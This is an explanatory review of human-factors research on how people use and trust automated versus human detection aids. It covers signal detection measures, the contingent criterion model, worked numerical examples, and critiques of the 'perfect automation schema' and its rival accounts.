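# Expert, novice and automated-aid labels in detection tasks, and the perfect automation schema

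## How source-label experiments on detection aids work

In a detection task, a person repeatedly decides whether a target is present. In one common laboratory version, the person plays an airport screener. Each trial shows an X-ray image of a bag, along with a message from an aid that reads either "knife" or "clear". The person can use or ignore the message when deciding whether to stop the bag or let it pass. The aid is usually right, but nothing on the screen shows when it is wrong.

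Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, ran a task of this kind with 30 certified screeners and 31 students. Half of the images contained a gun or a knife, and participants had up to 20 seconds to click "OK" or "Not OK". Half of each group could use an automated aid that was right 75% of the time, but they knew only that it might sometimes fail.

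A source-label experiment takes such a task and varies what people believe about where the advice comes from. Everyone sees the same bags and the same messages, including the same errors. Before the first bag, some participants read that the messages come from a computer, others that they come from a human expert, and others that they come from a human novice. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes similar instructions for a task in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Some students expected advice from a computer routine called a "contrast detector", while others expected to see the previous participant's decisions. Both groups read that their aid was not perfect.

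Participants all receive the same advice, and chance decides which description of its source they read. If the groups behave differently, the description caused it. Outside the laboratory, the cause is harder to identify because people and machines make different mistakes at different rates, so someone who listens more to the machine may have noticed that it is better. Researchers have used this design to look for a "perfect automation schema", a proposed stereotype that machines perform almost without error.

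A label can suggest several traits at once, though. "Computer" may bring to mind accuracy, but also consistency, freedom from fatigue, or a particular kind of stupid mistake, and you can't tell from a difference between the "computer" and "novice" groups which of these caused it. Including a human expert as well as a human novice helps a little, because those two descriptions differ in pedigree (the stated level of expertise) while the source stays human. Timing also matters, because participants have little except the description to rely on when they judge the first bag. By the hundredth, those who have received feedback have also seen when the aid was right and wrong.

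### Scoring the screener

Each trial ends in one of four ways. Stopping a bag with a knife in it is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Stopping a harmless bag is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of knife bags the screener stops, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless bags the screener stops.

Neither rate is much use alone, since a screener who stops everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can see the difference from how ready the person is to call "knife". It treats each image as giving the screener some amount of evidence for a knife. Knife bags give more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the two bell curves overlap, so the screener has to pick a cutoff and stop every bag above it. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is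 the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

A hypothetical screener sees 100 bags with knives and 100 without, and stops 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. Since z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.10) = −1.28, sensitivity (d′) is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, put chance performance at a d′ of 0 and near-perfect performance at 5. The criterion (c) is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22, and the positive value means the screener is slightly reluctant to stop a bag. A more nervous colleague might stop 93 of the knife bags and 25 of the harmless ones, which gives nearly the same d′ (2.15) but a c of −0.40.

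These formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which seems to be false for X-ray images. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) conclude that d′ is not a valid measure there, and recommend also calculating a variant in which the curve for harmless bags is half as wide as the curve for target bags. With curves of those widths, if the invented screener became more willing to stop bags and F rose from 10% to 50%, H would rise to 93% and the ordinary d′ would fall from 2.12 to 1.48, even though the screener's ability to tell target bags from harmless ones had not changed. So a modest effect of a label on d′ in an X-ray task could be the result of a criterion shift alone.

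### Following an aid and agreeing with it

Researchers usually score responses to the two kinds of message separately. Chavaillaz and colleagues used these proportions, written here for the knife task:

compliance = bags stopped after a "knife" message ÷ all "knife" messages

reliance = bags passed after a "clear" message ÷ all "clear" messages

Dependence covers the two together. Many authors use "reliance" for any following of an aid, which causes some confusion. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that these terms describe observable behaviour and imply no particular psychological cause. The raw proportions don't even show that the person looked at the aid.

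Suppose the invented screener now has an aid that is right on 90% of knife bags and 90% of harmless ones, but ignores it completely, and that the screener's mistakes are independent of the aid's. The aid displays "knife" for 100 bags, of which 90 contain knives. The screener stops 72 of the 90 with knives and one of the ten harmless ones, so compliance is 73%. The aid displays "clear" for the remaining 100. The screener passes 81 of the 90 harmless bags and two of the ten with knives, so reliance is 83%. Overall, the screener agrees with the aid on 78% of bags despite ignoring it. A screener who is right 95% of the time and also ignores the aid will agree with it on 86%.

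When the aid is right, a person who spots the target unaided and a person who just copies the aid press the same button. Their responses differ on the 20 bags where the aid is wrong. On those bags, the first screener agrees with the aid three times and the sharper one once, while a person who copies every message agrees all 20 times.

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, ran into this problem with 126 people who had to pick out the one hostile ship among six. An aid highlighted a suspect and was right 87% of the time. Participants chose the aid's ship on 87% of trials, but they could have done so whether they relied on the aid heavily or hardly at all. When the aid was wrong, they still chose its ship 71% of the time. People working alone would seldom pick that particular ship out of the five wrong ones unless the same movements had fooled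 both them and the aid, so the 71% figure is much better evidence that participants followed the aid.

Another approach is to ask for a decision before showing the advice, then let the person revise it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note that even then, a trial is uninformative if the first decision already matches the advice. This two-step procedure has become standard in research on AI advice, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Eight of the 22 reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often people switched after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis object that neither measure takes into account whether the advice was correct. The procedure also changes the task, because someone who has already answered "clear" has to reverse that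 decision to follow an aid that disagrees, while a screener who sees the image and message together does not.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, kept image and message together and added a block of trials without the aid. They then measured how far each message moved the person's criterion from that baseline:

compliance = c without the aid − c after a "knife" message

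reliance = c after a "clear" message − c without the aid

The screener who ignores the aid scores zero on both, as one would want.

The choice of measure can change what a result means. Chavaillaz and colleagues found that certified screeners were more compliant and more reliant than students, although the two groups rated their trust in the aid about equally. They suggest that the screeners used the aid to confirm decisions they had reached through their own expertise. But they measured compliance and reliance as raw proportions, and their aid never missed a target, so every "No target" message was correct. In that set-up, people who are better at reading X-rays would score higher on reliance, and probably on compliance too, without giving the aid any more weight.

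### How advice moves the criterion

The contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, is the usual account of how a person uses a yes-or-no message. In this model, the message changes how much evidence the screener demands from the image, not how well the screener sees it. A "knife" message lowers this cutoff, so that a vague blade-like shadow is enough to stop the bag, and a "clear" message raises it.

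How far it should move depends on how often the message is right. Suppose that half of all bags contain knives, that the aid errs equally often on both kinds of bag, and that a miss costs as much as a false alarm. When a 90% reliable aid displays "knife", nine such bags in ten really contain one, so the odds are 9 to 1 before the screener has looked at anything. The image then contributes a likelihood ratio: how many times likelier this picture is to come from a knife bag than from a harmless one. Multiplying the odds by the ratio gives the final odds, and the best policy is to stop the bag whenever these exceed 1. That happens when the likelihood ratio is above 1/9. In general, if p is the probability of a knife given the message, the ideal cutoff is

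β = (1 − p) / p

which gives 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for the 90% aid and 0.3/0.7 = 3/7 for a 70% aid. So after a "knife" message from the better aid, the screener should pass the bag only if the image is more than nine times likelier to come from a harmless bag. With the weaker aid, a factor of two and a third is enough. After "clear" the cutoffs turn upside down, to 9 and 7/3.

These results depend on the even split of bags. If only one bag in a hundred held a knife, a "knife" message from the same 90% aid would be right about one time in twelve, and the ideal cutoff would be 11. The share of "knife" messages that are correct, called the aid's predictive value, is what matters to the screener, and people seem to respond to it. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners with simulated explosives-detection aids and found that compliance depended on the aid's predictive value.

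A label can affect the cutoff through p. The screener doesn't know the true p and may use the description of the source to estimate it. Suppose the aid is 90% reliable for everyone, but one description leads people to believe it is 90% reliable and another leads them to believe 70%. Both groups have the invented screener's d′ of 2.12, and both choose the ideal cutoff for what they believe. Dividing the natural logarithm of β by d′ gives the cutoff on the scale of c.

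| | Believes the aid is 90% reliable | Believes the aid is 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion c after "knife" | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Knife bags stopped after "knife" | 98% | 93% |
| Harmless bags stopped after "knife" | 49% | 25% |
| d′ on those trials | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Compliance | 93% | 86% |
| d′ over all aided trials together | 3.03 | 2.68 |

The label has changed how often people stop bags but not how well they tell the bags apart. The last row needs care because many experiments report a single d′ for a whole block of aided trials, combining trials with a low cutoff and trials with a high one. The online supplement *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions* gives formulas showing that this combined d′ reflects some of the aid's information as well as the screener's, and more of the aid's information when the cutoffs move further. A higher d′ under one label may therefore mean only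 that people gave good advice more weight.

Labels could also affect the screener's own d′ by changing how hard the screener tries. Dzindolet and colleagues expect people who think an aid is better than they are to feel dispensable and make less effort. A screener who stops searching properly because "the computer will catch it" loses sensitivity, and the contingent criterion model does not account for that loss.

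The model is only partly right about people. Bartlett and McCarley report that in earlier experiments criteria moved in the predicted direction after each message, but by less than the ideal amount, a pattern that Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) call "sluggish" in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. Bartlett and McCarley also point out that any strategy in which a person tends to agree with the aid will produce such a shift. In a rival coin-toss model, the person copies the aid on a random half of the trials and decides alone on the rest. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) compared several models with the performance of people who used a 93% reliable aid to search X-rayed bags for knives, and the coin-toss model came closest.

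If the invented screener copied the 90% aid in this way, c would go from 0.22 to −0.70 after "knife" and to 0.95 after "clear", which looks just like a contingent criterion. The copying would show up in d′, which would drop from 2.12 to about 1.2 after "knife" and 1.4 after "clear", because copied answers don't depend on the image. Under this strategy, a label would change how often people copy, and the drop in d′ would not show that they had searched less carefully.

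### Trust, perceived reliability and the decision to follow

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This differs from a belief about reliability, such as the belief that an aid is right 90% of the time. In their account, beliefs influence attitudes, attitudes influence intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on.

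A label can also make an aid seem more reliable without changing how people use it, because people compare the aid with themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that use depends on the gap between how good the aid seems and how good people believe they are. Someone who rates the aid's accuracy at 90% and their own at 95% has a reason to ignore the aid, so a label that raised their rating of it from 80% to 90% might not change their responses.

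Trust ratings are loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed an AI system's advice, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation. Patton and colleagues gave some participants a written reason for each of the aid's suggestions. Average trust was higher with the reasons than without them (5.49 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale), but agreement with the aid hardly differed (88% against 86%). An experimenter who finds that a label changes people's trust ratings or their forecasts of the aid's errors therefore still has to check whether it changes which bags they stop.

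Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse as a person's error rate when the aid was wrong, and disuse as the error rate when it was right. These scores are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A screener with a d′ of 2.12 who uses the 90% aid in the ideal way will err on 49% of the bags where the aid is wrong and on 2% of those where it is right. The 49% looks like heavy misuse, even though this screener could not do better overall.

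The same difficulty affects comparisons between aids. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students a quality-control task with an aid whose messages were right either 90% or 70% of the time. The first aid was designed to be better than the students at the task, and the second worse. The students relied too little on the better aid, and feedback on their decisions reduced this underuse. They also used the weaker aid, which Wiczorek and Meyer count as misuse, and feedback did not reduce it. But a person with a d′ of 1.68, the level Wiczorek and Meyer aimed for in their students, could raise it to about 1.88 by giving the weaker aid the optimal weight, if its errors are independent of the person's own. Using the weaker aid is therefore misuse only when a person gives it more than that weight.

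## What the perfect automation schema claims, and what rival accounts predict

The idea of a perfect automation schema came from an attempt to explain misuse and disuse of automation with a single theory. Dzindolet and colleagues published their framework of automation use in 2001, with military decision aids in mind. The framework easily explained why people would overuse a machine, but it was harder to explain why people who thought highly of a machine would abandon it. The 2001 framework did not mention a schema, and members of the same group added one in 2002.

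### Comparing the aid with oneself

In the framework, the decision to use an aid depends on a comparison:

1. The person estimates how often the aid is right. Before seeing it work they can only go by stereotypes, and a "bias toward automation" makes the estimate too high if the aid is a machine.
2. The person estimates how often they would be right alone. This estimate also tends to be too high, because people overrate their own abilities.
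3. The person compares the two estimates. The result is the aid's perceived utility.
4. If the aid comes out ahead, the person tends to use it. Otherwise they tend to depend on themselves.

The invented screener from the previous section was right on 85% of bags. Suppose they believe they are right on 90%, and they get an aid that is right on 90%. If they expect the aid to be right on 93%, they use it. If a few errors lower their estimate to 88%, they stop using it, although it is still five points more accurate than they are. Misuse happens when someone overrates an aid that is less accurate than they are.

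On this account, making an aid more reliable may not change how much people use it. The improvement should matter only if people go from rating the aid below themselves to rating it above. Dzindolet and colleagues apply this reasoning to a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which participants did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system handled a third, a monitoring task. The system's accuracy was constant at 87.5% for some participants and 56.25% for others, and both groups depended on it too much. The explanation works only if the second group thought a system that was wrong nearly half the time was still better than they were.

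The comparison also suits a single choice better than repeated advice. Someone who has to choose once whether their own answers or the aid's will count should pick the better of the two. But a screener who sees a message with every bag can gain by giving a weaker aid a little weight, as the contingent criterion model shows, so it can be sensible to use an aid with negative perceived utility.

The framework includes influences other than perceived utility. People may copy advice because it saves them thinking, which Mosier and Skitka named "automation bias". Despite its name, this is different from the bias toward automation, and Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to copy human advice in the same way. They also expect people to use an aid more when they are tired, bored or busy with other tasks, and less when the stakes are high. Some people may refuse an aid because they like to feel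 in control. Others feel they ought to earn a reward through their own work, a reason students gave more often when the aid was human. A label can therefore change how people use an aid without changing how reliable they think it is.

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish appraisal errors from action errors in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*. A person makes an appraisal error by misjudging which option is better, and an action error by knowing which is better but still choosing the worse one. Only appraisal errors are evidence about perceived reliability, and someone who looks only at which option people chose can't tell the two apart.

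### From high expectations to disuse

In experiments by members of the same group, most students chose to rely on themselves even after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had. People who overrate machines would be expected to use them too much, not too little. Overconfidence in their own ability doesn't explain the students' choice well either, because they had feedback on both scores.

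A schema is a set of expectations that a person uses to interpret new information. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) describes how a schema about machines could lead to disuse. People expect automation to perform perfectly, so they readily remember its errors. They then underestimate how reliable it has been and stop using it. A colleague's errors would not stand out as much, because people expect colleagues to make occasional mistakes.

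This explanation relies heavily on memory, and an experimenter could test that role directly. Participants who think their advice comes from a machine should recall more errors than participants who received identical advice from a human. If both groups recall the same number but the first group judges the aid more harshly, something other than memory is responsible for the harsher judgment.

Researchers have since used the term in several ways. In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, it means assuming that a machine is perfect before knowing anything about how it behaves. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* treats it as a trait that varies between people and includes all-or-none belief. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, use it for a sequence in which people trust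 a machine more than a human at first and less than a human once it has failed. An experiment can support the schema in one of these senses and count against it in another.

### Three claims and four labels

The schema contains at least three claims that experimenters can test separately:

- Before seeing an aid work, people expect a machine to make almost no errors.
- After the same errors, people's opinion of a machine falls further than their opinion of a human.
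- When the aid then gives correct advice for a while, their opinion of the machine recovers more slowly.

Testing them properly means varying pedigree as well as source. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, did this in a luggage-screening task, with "expert" and "novice" versions of both the machine and the human. If people hold the schema about machines as such, the results should look like this:

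| Label | Expected reliability at the start | Fall after errors | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert machine | Near-perfect | Steep | Slow |
| Novice machine | Near-perfect or not far off | Steep | Slow |
| Human expert | High, with some errors | Shallow | Faster |
| Human novice | Middling | Shallow | Faster |

Calling a machine a novice more or less tells participants that it makes errors, so a modest forecast of its accuracy would not be strong evidence against the schema. But students in an experiment by Dzindolet's group had also read that their aid was not perfect, yet they forecast 93% accuracy for a machine and 77% for a human. At the very least, people who hold the schema should expect more from a novice machine than from a human novice, and lose more confidence in the machine when it errs.

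The steeper fall is probably the best known of the three claims, and *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* repeats it as an established finding. But a steeper fall in measured dependence may not mean a steeper fall in trust. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in two simulated process-control experiments. Trust was related to how people allocated tasks in the same general way for both, but less strongly for human partners. The same loss of trust could therefore reduce dependence on a machine more than dependence on a person.

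### Expertise without a belief about machines

The 93% and 77% forecasts came from an uneven comparison between a purpose-built contrast detector and a previous participant with no special expertise. Students could expect more from the detector without believing anything special about machines.

People may expect a lot from experts of any kind and react badly when one makes a mistake. Social psychologists had already found that people trust human experts more than novices and follow their advice more often. Rieger and colleagues point out that the human aids in earlier studies were not experts in the subject, and they consider expert advice a much more realistic comparison. Spain applies a similar idea to machines alone, suggesting that people may judge an imperfect expert system more harshly than an imperfect novice one because they expect the expert system to perform perfectly.

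If the expertise account is right, opinion of the expert machine and the human expert should start high and fall a long way, while opinion of both novices should start lower and fall less. With pedigree held constant, it should make no difference whether the source is a human or a machine. The most informative comparison is between the novice machine and the human expert, because the schema implies that opinion of the novice machine will fall further and the expertise account implies the opposite. An experiment that only compares a sophisticated machine with a human novice can't separate the two accounts, since both predict the same result.

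Spain's version has a difficulty, though, because Spain also suggests that people look for information that confirms what they expect. Someone who did this with an expert would tend to overlook or excuse its errors, which should make them less damaging. Whether an expert label makes errors more or less damaging overall depends on which tendency is stronger, and the expertise account gives no way to predict that.

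### Errors a person would not have made

People may also judge an aid by how foolish its errors look. Suppose the screener sees a large knife in an otherwise empty bag, and the aid displays "clear". The screener learns that the aid can miss something anyone would catch. If a laptop covers most of the knife, and the screener missed it too, the same error is much easier to forgive. Real machines often fail on cases that people find easy, so people could quickly lose confidence in them without ever having expected perfection.

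There is some evidence for this. Spain cites a 2006 study by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, which found that automation errors on tasks people find easy damaged trust more than errors on difficult ones. Maltz and Shinar (2003) found that automated cues helped people detect targets in difficult images but made them worse at it in easy ones. They attributed the decline to extra workload, while Spain thinks people may have spotted the aid's errors more easily in the easy images and stopped trusting it. Maltz and Shinar did not measure trust, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

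*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) comes closer to a direct test because the experimenters knew how each person had done without help. When the automation got a trial right, trust rose more if the person had got it wrong. The effect that matters most here, a larger fall in trust when the automation failed on a trial the person had got right, had only marginal support.

A bigger problem is that participants in a source-label experiment all see the same errors. An obvious miss is just as obvious under either label, so this account alone predicts no difference between the four cells. To predict one, it needs a further assumption. For example, people might assume that a human who missed an obvious knife had a lapse of attention, but that a machine that missed it cannot recognise knives properly. The label should then matter a good deal for errors on easy bags and very little for errors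 on hard ones. The schema does not predict that pattern if participants receive feedback on every trial and so notice all the errors.

### Errors that will happen again

This further assumption resembles the account in Madhavan and Wiegmann's review, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (2007). Langer, König and colleagues (2022) summarise that account in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. In their summary, people see humans as adaptable and machines as invariant, and expect machines to be close to perfect because somebody developed them for a particular purpose. People therefore watch more closely for a machine's errors and forgive them less.

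The belief that machines are invariant could produce most of this without the high expectations. A colleague who misses a knife may be tired or distracted and will probably do better after a break, but a program that misses a knife will miss the same kind of knife tomorrow. Anyone who reasons like this will treat the program's error as better evidence of future performance. They will therefore lower their opinion of a machine more than of a human for the same error, even if they thought the machine was mediocre to begin with.

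Like the schema, this account predicts that confidence in both machines will fall steeply and recover slowly. But it does not require people to start out expecting the machines to be near-perfect, or even better than the humans. Confidence in the human novice might recover fastest, since people expect novices to learn. A fixed fault is also predictable, so loss of confidence in a machine could be quite narrow. If the screener works out that the aid only misses knives seen edge-on, they can check for those and keep relying on it for everything else.

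Langer and colleagues tested some of these ideas outside detection. Participants made twelve rounds of hiring decisions using shortlists from either a human colleague or an automated system. In rounds five to eight the shortlists consisted mostly of men, and before round nine participants received an excuse for this. Langer and colleagues expected the excuse to work better for the human, who might try harder next time, than for the system, which would need an update, and it did. But participants also started with less trust in the system and lost less trust in it over the biased shortlists, the opposite of what Madhavan and Wiegmann's account implies. Discrimination may be a special case, because people may not believe that a machine actively discriminates.

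Machines also differ in how fixed they seem. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* reviews research which found that people trust a system more when it can be adjusted, and that consumers prefer automation that can learn. Under the fixed-cause account, people who assume that such a system will correct its faults should forgive its errors more readily than those of a program that stays the same.

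A simpler explanation for slow forgiveness may be that people are kinder to advisers who seem like them, regardless of their initial expectations. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* covers an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people forgave bad advice from a human but not from an automated adviser. The participants also felt they had more in common with the human.

### How far should an estimate fall?

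A steeper fall for machines may not need a psychological explanation, because a higher starting estimate has more room to drop. The calculation below illustrates this, using the 93% and 77% forecasts as starting points. Everything else in it is invented.

Suppose that a person starts with an estimate m of the aid's reliability, and holds it as firmly as if they had already watched the aid for k trials. They then see n trials, on s of which the aid is right. Under a standard Bayesian rule, which treats the starting estimate as a set of earlier observations, the new estimate is

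(k × m + s) / (k + n)

Let both starting estimates be worth 20 trials. The 93% estimate then counts as 18.6 correct answers out of 20, and the 77% estimate as 15.4. Both groups watch 50 trials at 70% reliability, which gives 35 correct answers and 15 errors:

machine: (18.6 + 35) / 70 = 76.6%

human: (15.4 + 35) / 70 = 72.0%

The estimate for the machine has dropped by 16.4 points and the estimate for the human by 5. The machine's drop is more than three times as large, although both groups treated every error in the same way. The machine's estimate is still higher, and it would stay higher however long the task went on, because the gap shrinks towards zero but never changes sign.

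The contrast looks even more striking when the aid is 90% reliable. After 50 trials, the estimate of the machine's reliability falls from 93% to 90.9%, while the estimate of the human's rises from 77% to 86.3%. Both estimates are only moving towards the true 90%, but an experimenter might conclude that people punish machines and forgive humans.

The order can reverse if people hold one estimate more firmly than the other. They may be less sure about the machine, for example, because they have never used this program but have a lifetime's experience of other people. If the 93% estimate carries the weight of 5 trials and the 77% estimate the weight of 100, then 50 trials at 70% reliability lower the estimate for the machine to 72.1% and the estimate for the human to 74.7%. The estimate for the machine drops below the one for the human after about 14 trials.

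Counting machine errors too heavily, as the schema implies, also produces a reversal. With both estimates again worth 20 trials, the machine ends up behind if people count each of its errors as only slightly more than 1.3 errors. The next table shows the result if they count each error twice, and then the result after 50 more trials on which the machine makes no errors.

| | Machine after 50 trials | Human after 50 trials | Machine after 50 more, all correct | Human after 50 more, all correct |
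|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates worth 20 trials | 76.6% | 72.0% | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Machine estimate worth 5, human estimate worth 100 | 72.1% | 74.7% | 85.4% | 81.0% |
| Both worth 20, machine errors counted twice | 63.1% | 72.0% | 76.7% | 83.7% |

Even a steep fall in trust therefore does not show that people hold a schema. A reversal, in which people end up trusting a machine less than a human who gave the same advice, is better evidence. It rules out that people hold both estimates equally firmly and count all errors alike. The two aids would need to have the same pedigree, since people could end up trusting an expert machine less than a human novice because it fell short of its expert label. A reversal also leaves open whether people gave machine errors too much weight or held their initial opinion of the machine only loosely.

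Recovery distinguishes these two possibilities. A loosely held estimate moves quickly in both directions, so in the second row of the table the aid regains its lead after ten correct answers in a row. In the third row it never catches up, however long it stays correct. Slow forgiveness is therefore a more telling prediction than the steep fall, but testing it requires the experimenter to let the aid stop making errors.

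*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that in both of its studies, failures moved trust considerably more than successes did. This is evidence that people give errors extra weight, but the studies dealt with automation, and people may well give extra weight to other people's errors too.

### Explaining underestimates without a human comparison

Researchers often use the schema to explain why people underestimate how reliable an aid is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, suggest that people may do this because they expect the aid to be flawless. In their first experiment, 36 students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses with advice that was right 82% of the time, advice that was right 50% of the time, or no advice. The second experiment randomly mixed automated aids of different reliability. Neither experiment had a group that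 believed its advice came from a human, so neither can show that people treat machines differently from how they treat humans.

One study that Zhang and colleagues cite fits the schema rather poorly. Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants in a simulated warehouse that their automation was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. If disappointment causes underestimation, the people who expected 90% should have underestimated the most. Instead, their estimates were the most accurate, and the other two groups' estimates were too low. This looks more like the Bayesian case, in which the higher starting estimate stays higher. Simple updating does not explain why people who expected 75% and got 75% still gave a lower figure, but extra weight on errors would.

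That extra weight may not depend on the aid being a machine. In a loan-decision task, Rieger and colleagues found that participants estimated their aid's reliability at about 85%, well below its actual reliability, with no detectable difference between a machine and a human expert.

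## Forecasts of an aid's errors and the choice to depend on it

In some early studies of source labels, people read a piece of advice and gave their opinion of it. These opinions are relevant to the schema's first claim, that people expect almost no errors from a machine they haven't yet seen work, but they can't show how people react to errors.

In *The Turing Effect*, Lerch, Prietula and Kulik (1997) compared expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from specialists, with human experts and human novices. People favoured the expert systems over the human novices but not over the human experts. A researcher who had left out the human experts would have concluded that people prefer machines. But the name "expert system" implies expertise, so only the comparison with human experts holds pedigree roughly constant.

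In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998), 84 people judged advice that used the same arguments whether it supposedly came from an expert system or a human adviser. They thought the expert systems were more objective and rational than the human advisers. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system, but only if the advice was written in the "if this, then that" style of a computer's rules.

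A machine can be objective but inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy for everyone. People could therefore rate machines as highly objective and still expect them to make many errors. The result about difficulty is harder to interpret. If an expert-system label makes a problem look easy, it may also make people more confident that they can solve it alone. On the theory of perceived utility, in which people compare the aid with themselves, that confidence would make them less inclined to use the machine.

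### Fourteen errors in 200

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) ran three soldier-detection experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma, each of whom took part in only one. The students saw about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, for about three-quarters of a second each. Roughly half the slides contained a single soldier, who was sometimes easy to spot and sometimes well camouflaged.

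Before the students viewed 200 slides, Dzindolet and colleagues asked them how many errors their aid would make. Half of the students expected advice from the contrast detector before each decision and half from the previous participant, and both groups had been warned that the aid was not perfect. On average, students expected 14.19 errors from the machine and 46.17 from the human, or 93% and 77% correct. Guessing would produce about 100 errors, so the students placed the human about halfway between guessing and perfection.

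Dzindolet and colleagues describe participants as forecasting nearly perfect performance from the machine. They contrast this with earlier research, including a 1973 study by Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry, which reported that people start out with negative expectations of automation.

The students seem to have expected a good machine with a noticeable error rate, rather than a near-perfect one. Bartlett and McCarley call an aid with 93% reliability "highly" reliable, which seems fair. But an observer with no bias towards either answer who makes 14 errors in 200 (93% correct) has a d′ of about 2.9, while one who makes a single error has a d′ of just over 5.

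These forecasts matter because the schema attributes disuse to unexpected errors. Someone who forecasts 14 errors in 200 slides expects one about every 14 slides. If the aid is right 90% of the time, it will make 20. It is hard to see why six extra errors would make anyone give up on the aid, unless they had forgotten their forecast or gave each error far too much weight. However, if someone expected no errors at all, the first one would prove them wrong.

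The average could combine students who expected very few errors with students who expected many. If three-quarters of the students had forecast 5 errors and the rest had forecast 42, the average would still be about 14, and most of the group would hold a belief very close to the schema. The warning that the aid was not perfect may also have discouraged students from answering zero. So the 93% figure doesn't rule out a perfect automation schema in some people, but it is weak evidence that students in general had one.

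The 77% figure needs equally careful interpretation, because the previous participant was an untrained peer who presumably had the same brief glimpse of each slide. A student forecasting that person's errors was mostly forecasting how hard the task would be for someone like themselves. A computer does not miss things by blinking or looking at the wrong part of a photograph, so students could arrive at a gap of 32 errors just by thinking about this particular task.

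A better test would have included a skilled human, such as an experienced army scout. The results of Lerch, Prietula and Kulik suggest that this might have removed much of the gap. Madhavan and Wiegmann later addressed this question by collecting ratings of expert and novice versions of both sources before a luggage-screening task.

### Whose answers should earn the money?

The second measure was a choice with a small reward. In this version of the task, students decided whether each slide contained a soldier and rated their confidence before seeing the aid's decision. After the last slide, some of them learned how many errors they and the aid had made.

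The experimenters then offered a 50-cent coupon for the student union cafeteria for every correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials. Each student had to choose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count and explain the choice in writing.

Most students chose to rely on their own decisions, including 81% of those who learned that an automated aid had done far better than they had. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, in which 67% of students ignored an automated aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

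Students also refused help from humans, but Dzindolet and colleagues found more disuse of automated aids, even though students spoke more favourably of them. The researchers inferred the perfect automation schema from this mismatch. Students began with a higher opinion of the machine, so whatever led them to reject it more often must have happened during the task, when they saw its decisions and some of its mistakes. Under the schema, the machine's errors would have stood out more than a fellow student's, which would explain the change.

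The schema would explain the mismatch, but these experiments did not observe the schema directly. The mismatch is also less of a contradiction than it sounds, because students compared a machine with another student when forecasting errors but compared each aid with themselves when choosing. A student can consistently believe that the contrast detector is better than the last participant and that they themselves are better than both. The set-ups also differed, since the students who made forecasts expected to see each piece of advice before answering. The schema still has to explain why students turned down the machine more often than they turned down the human.

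In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore found a similar pattern in a different kind of task. People followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, including when they made numerical estimates about something they saw. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People can evidently prefer a machine's advice to another person's without preferring it to their own judgment. But these results don't explain why the Cameron students turned down human aids less often than automated ones.

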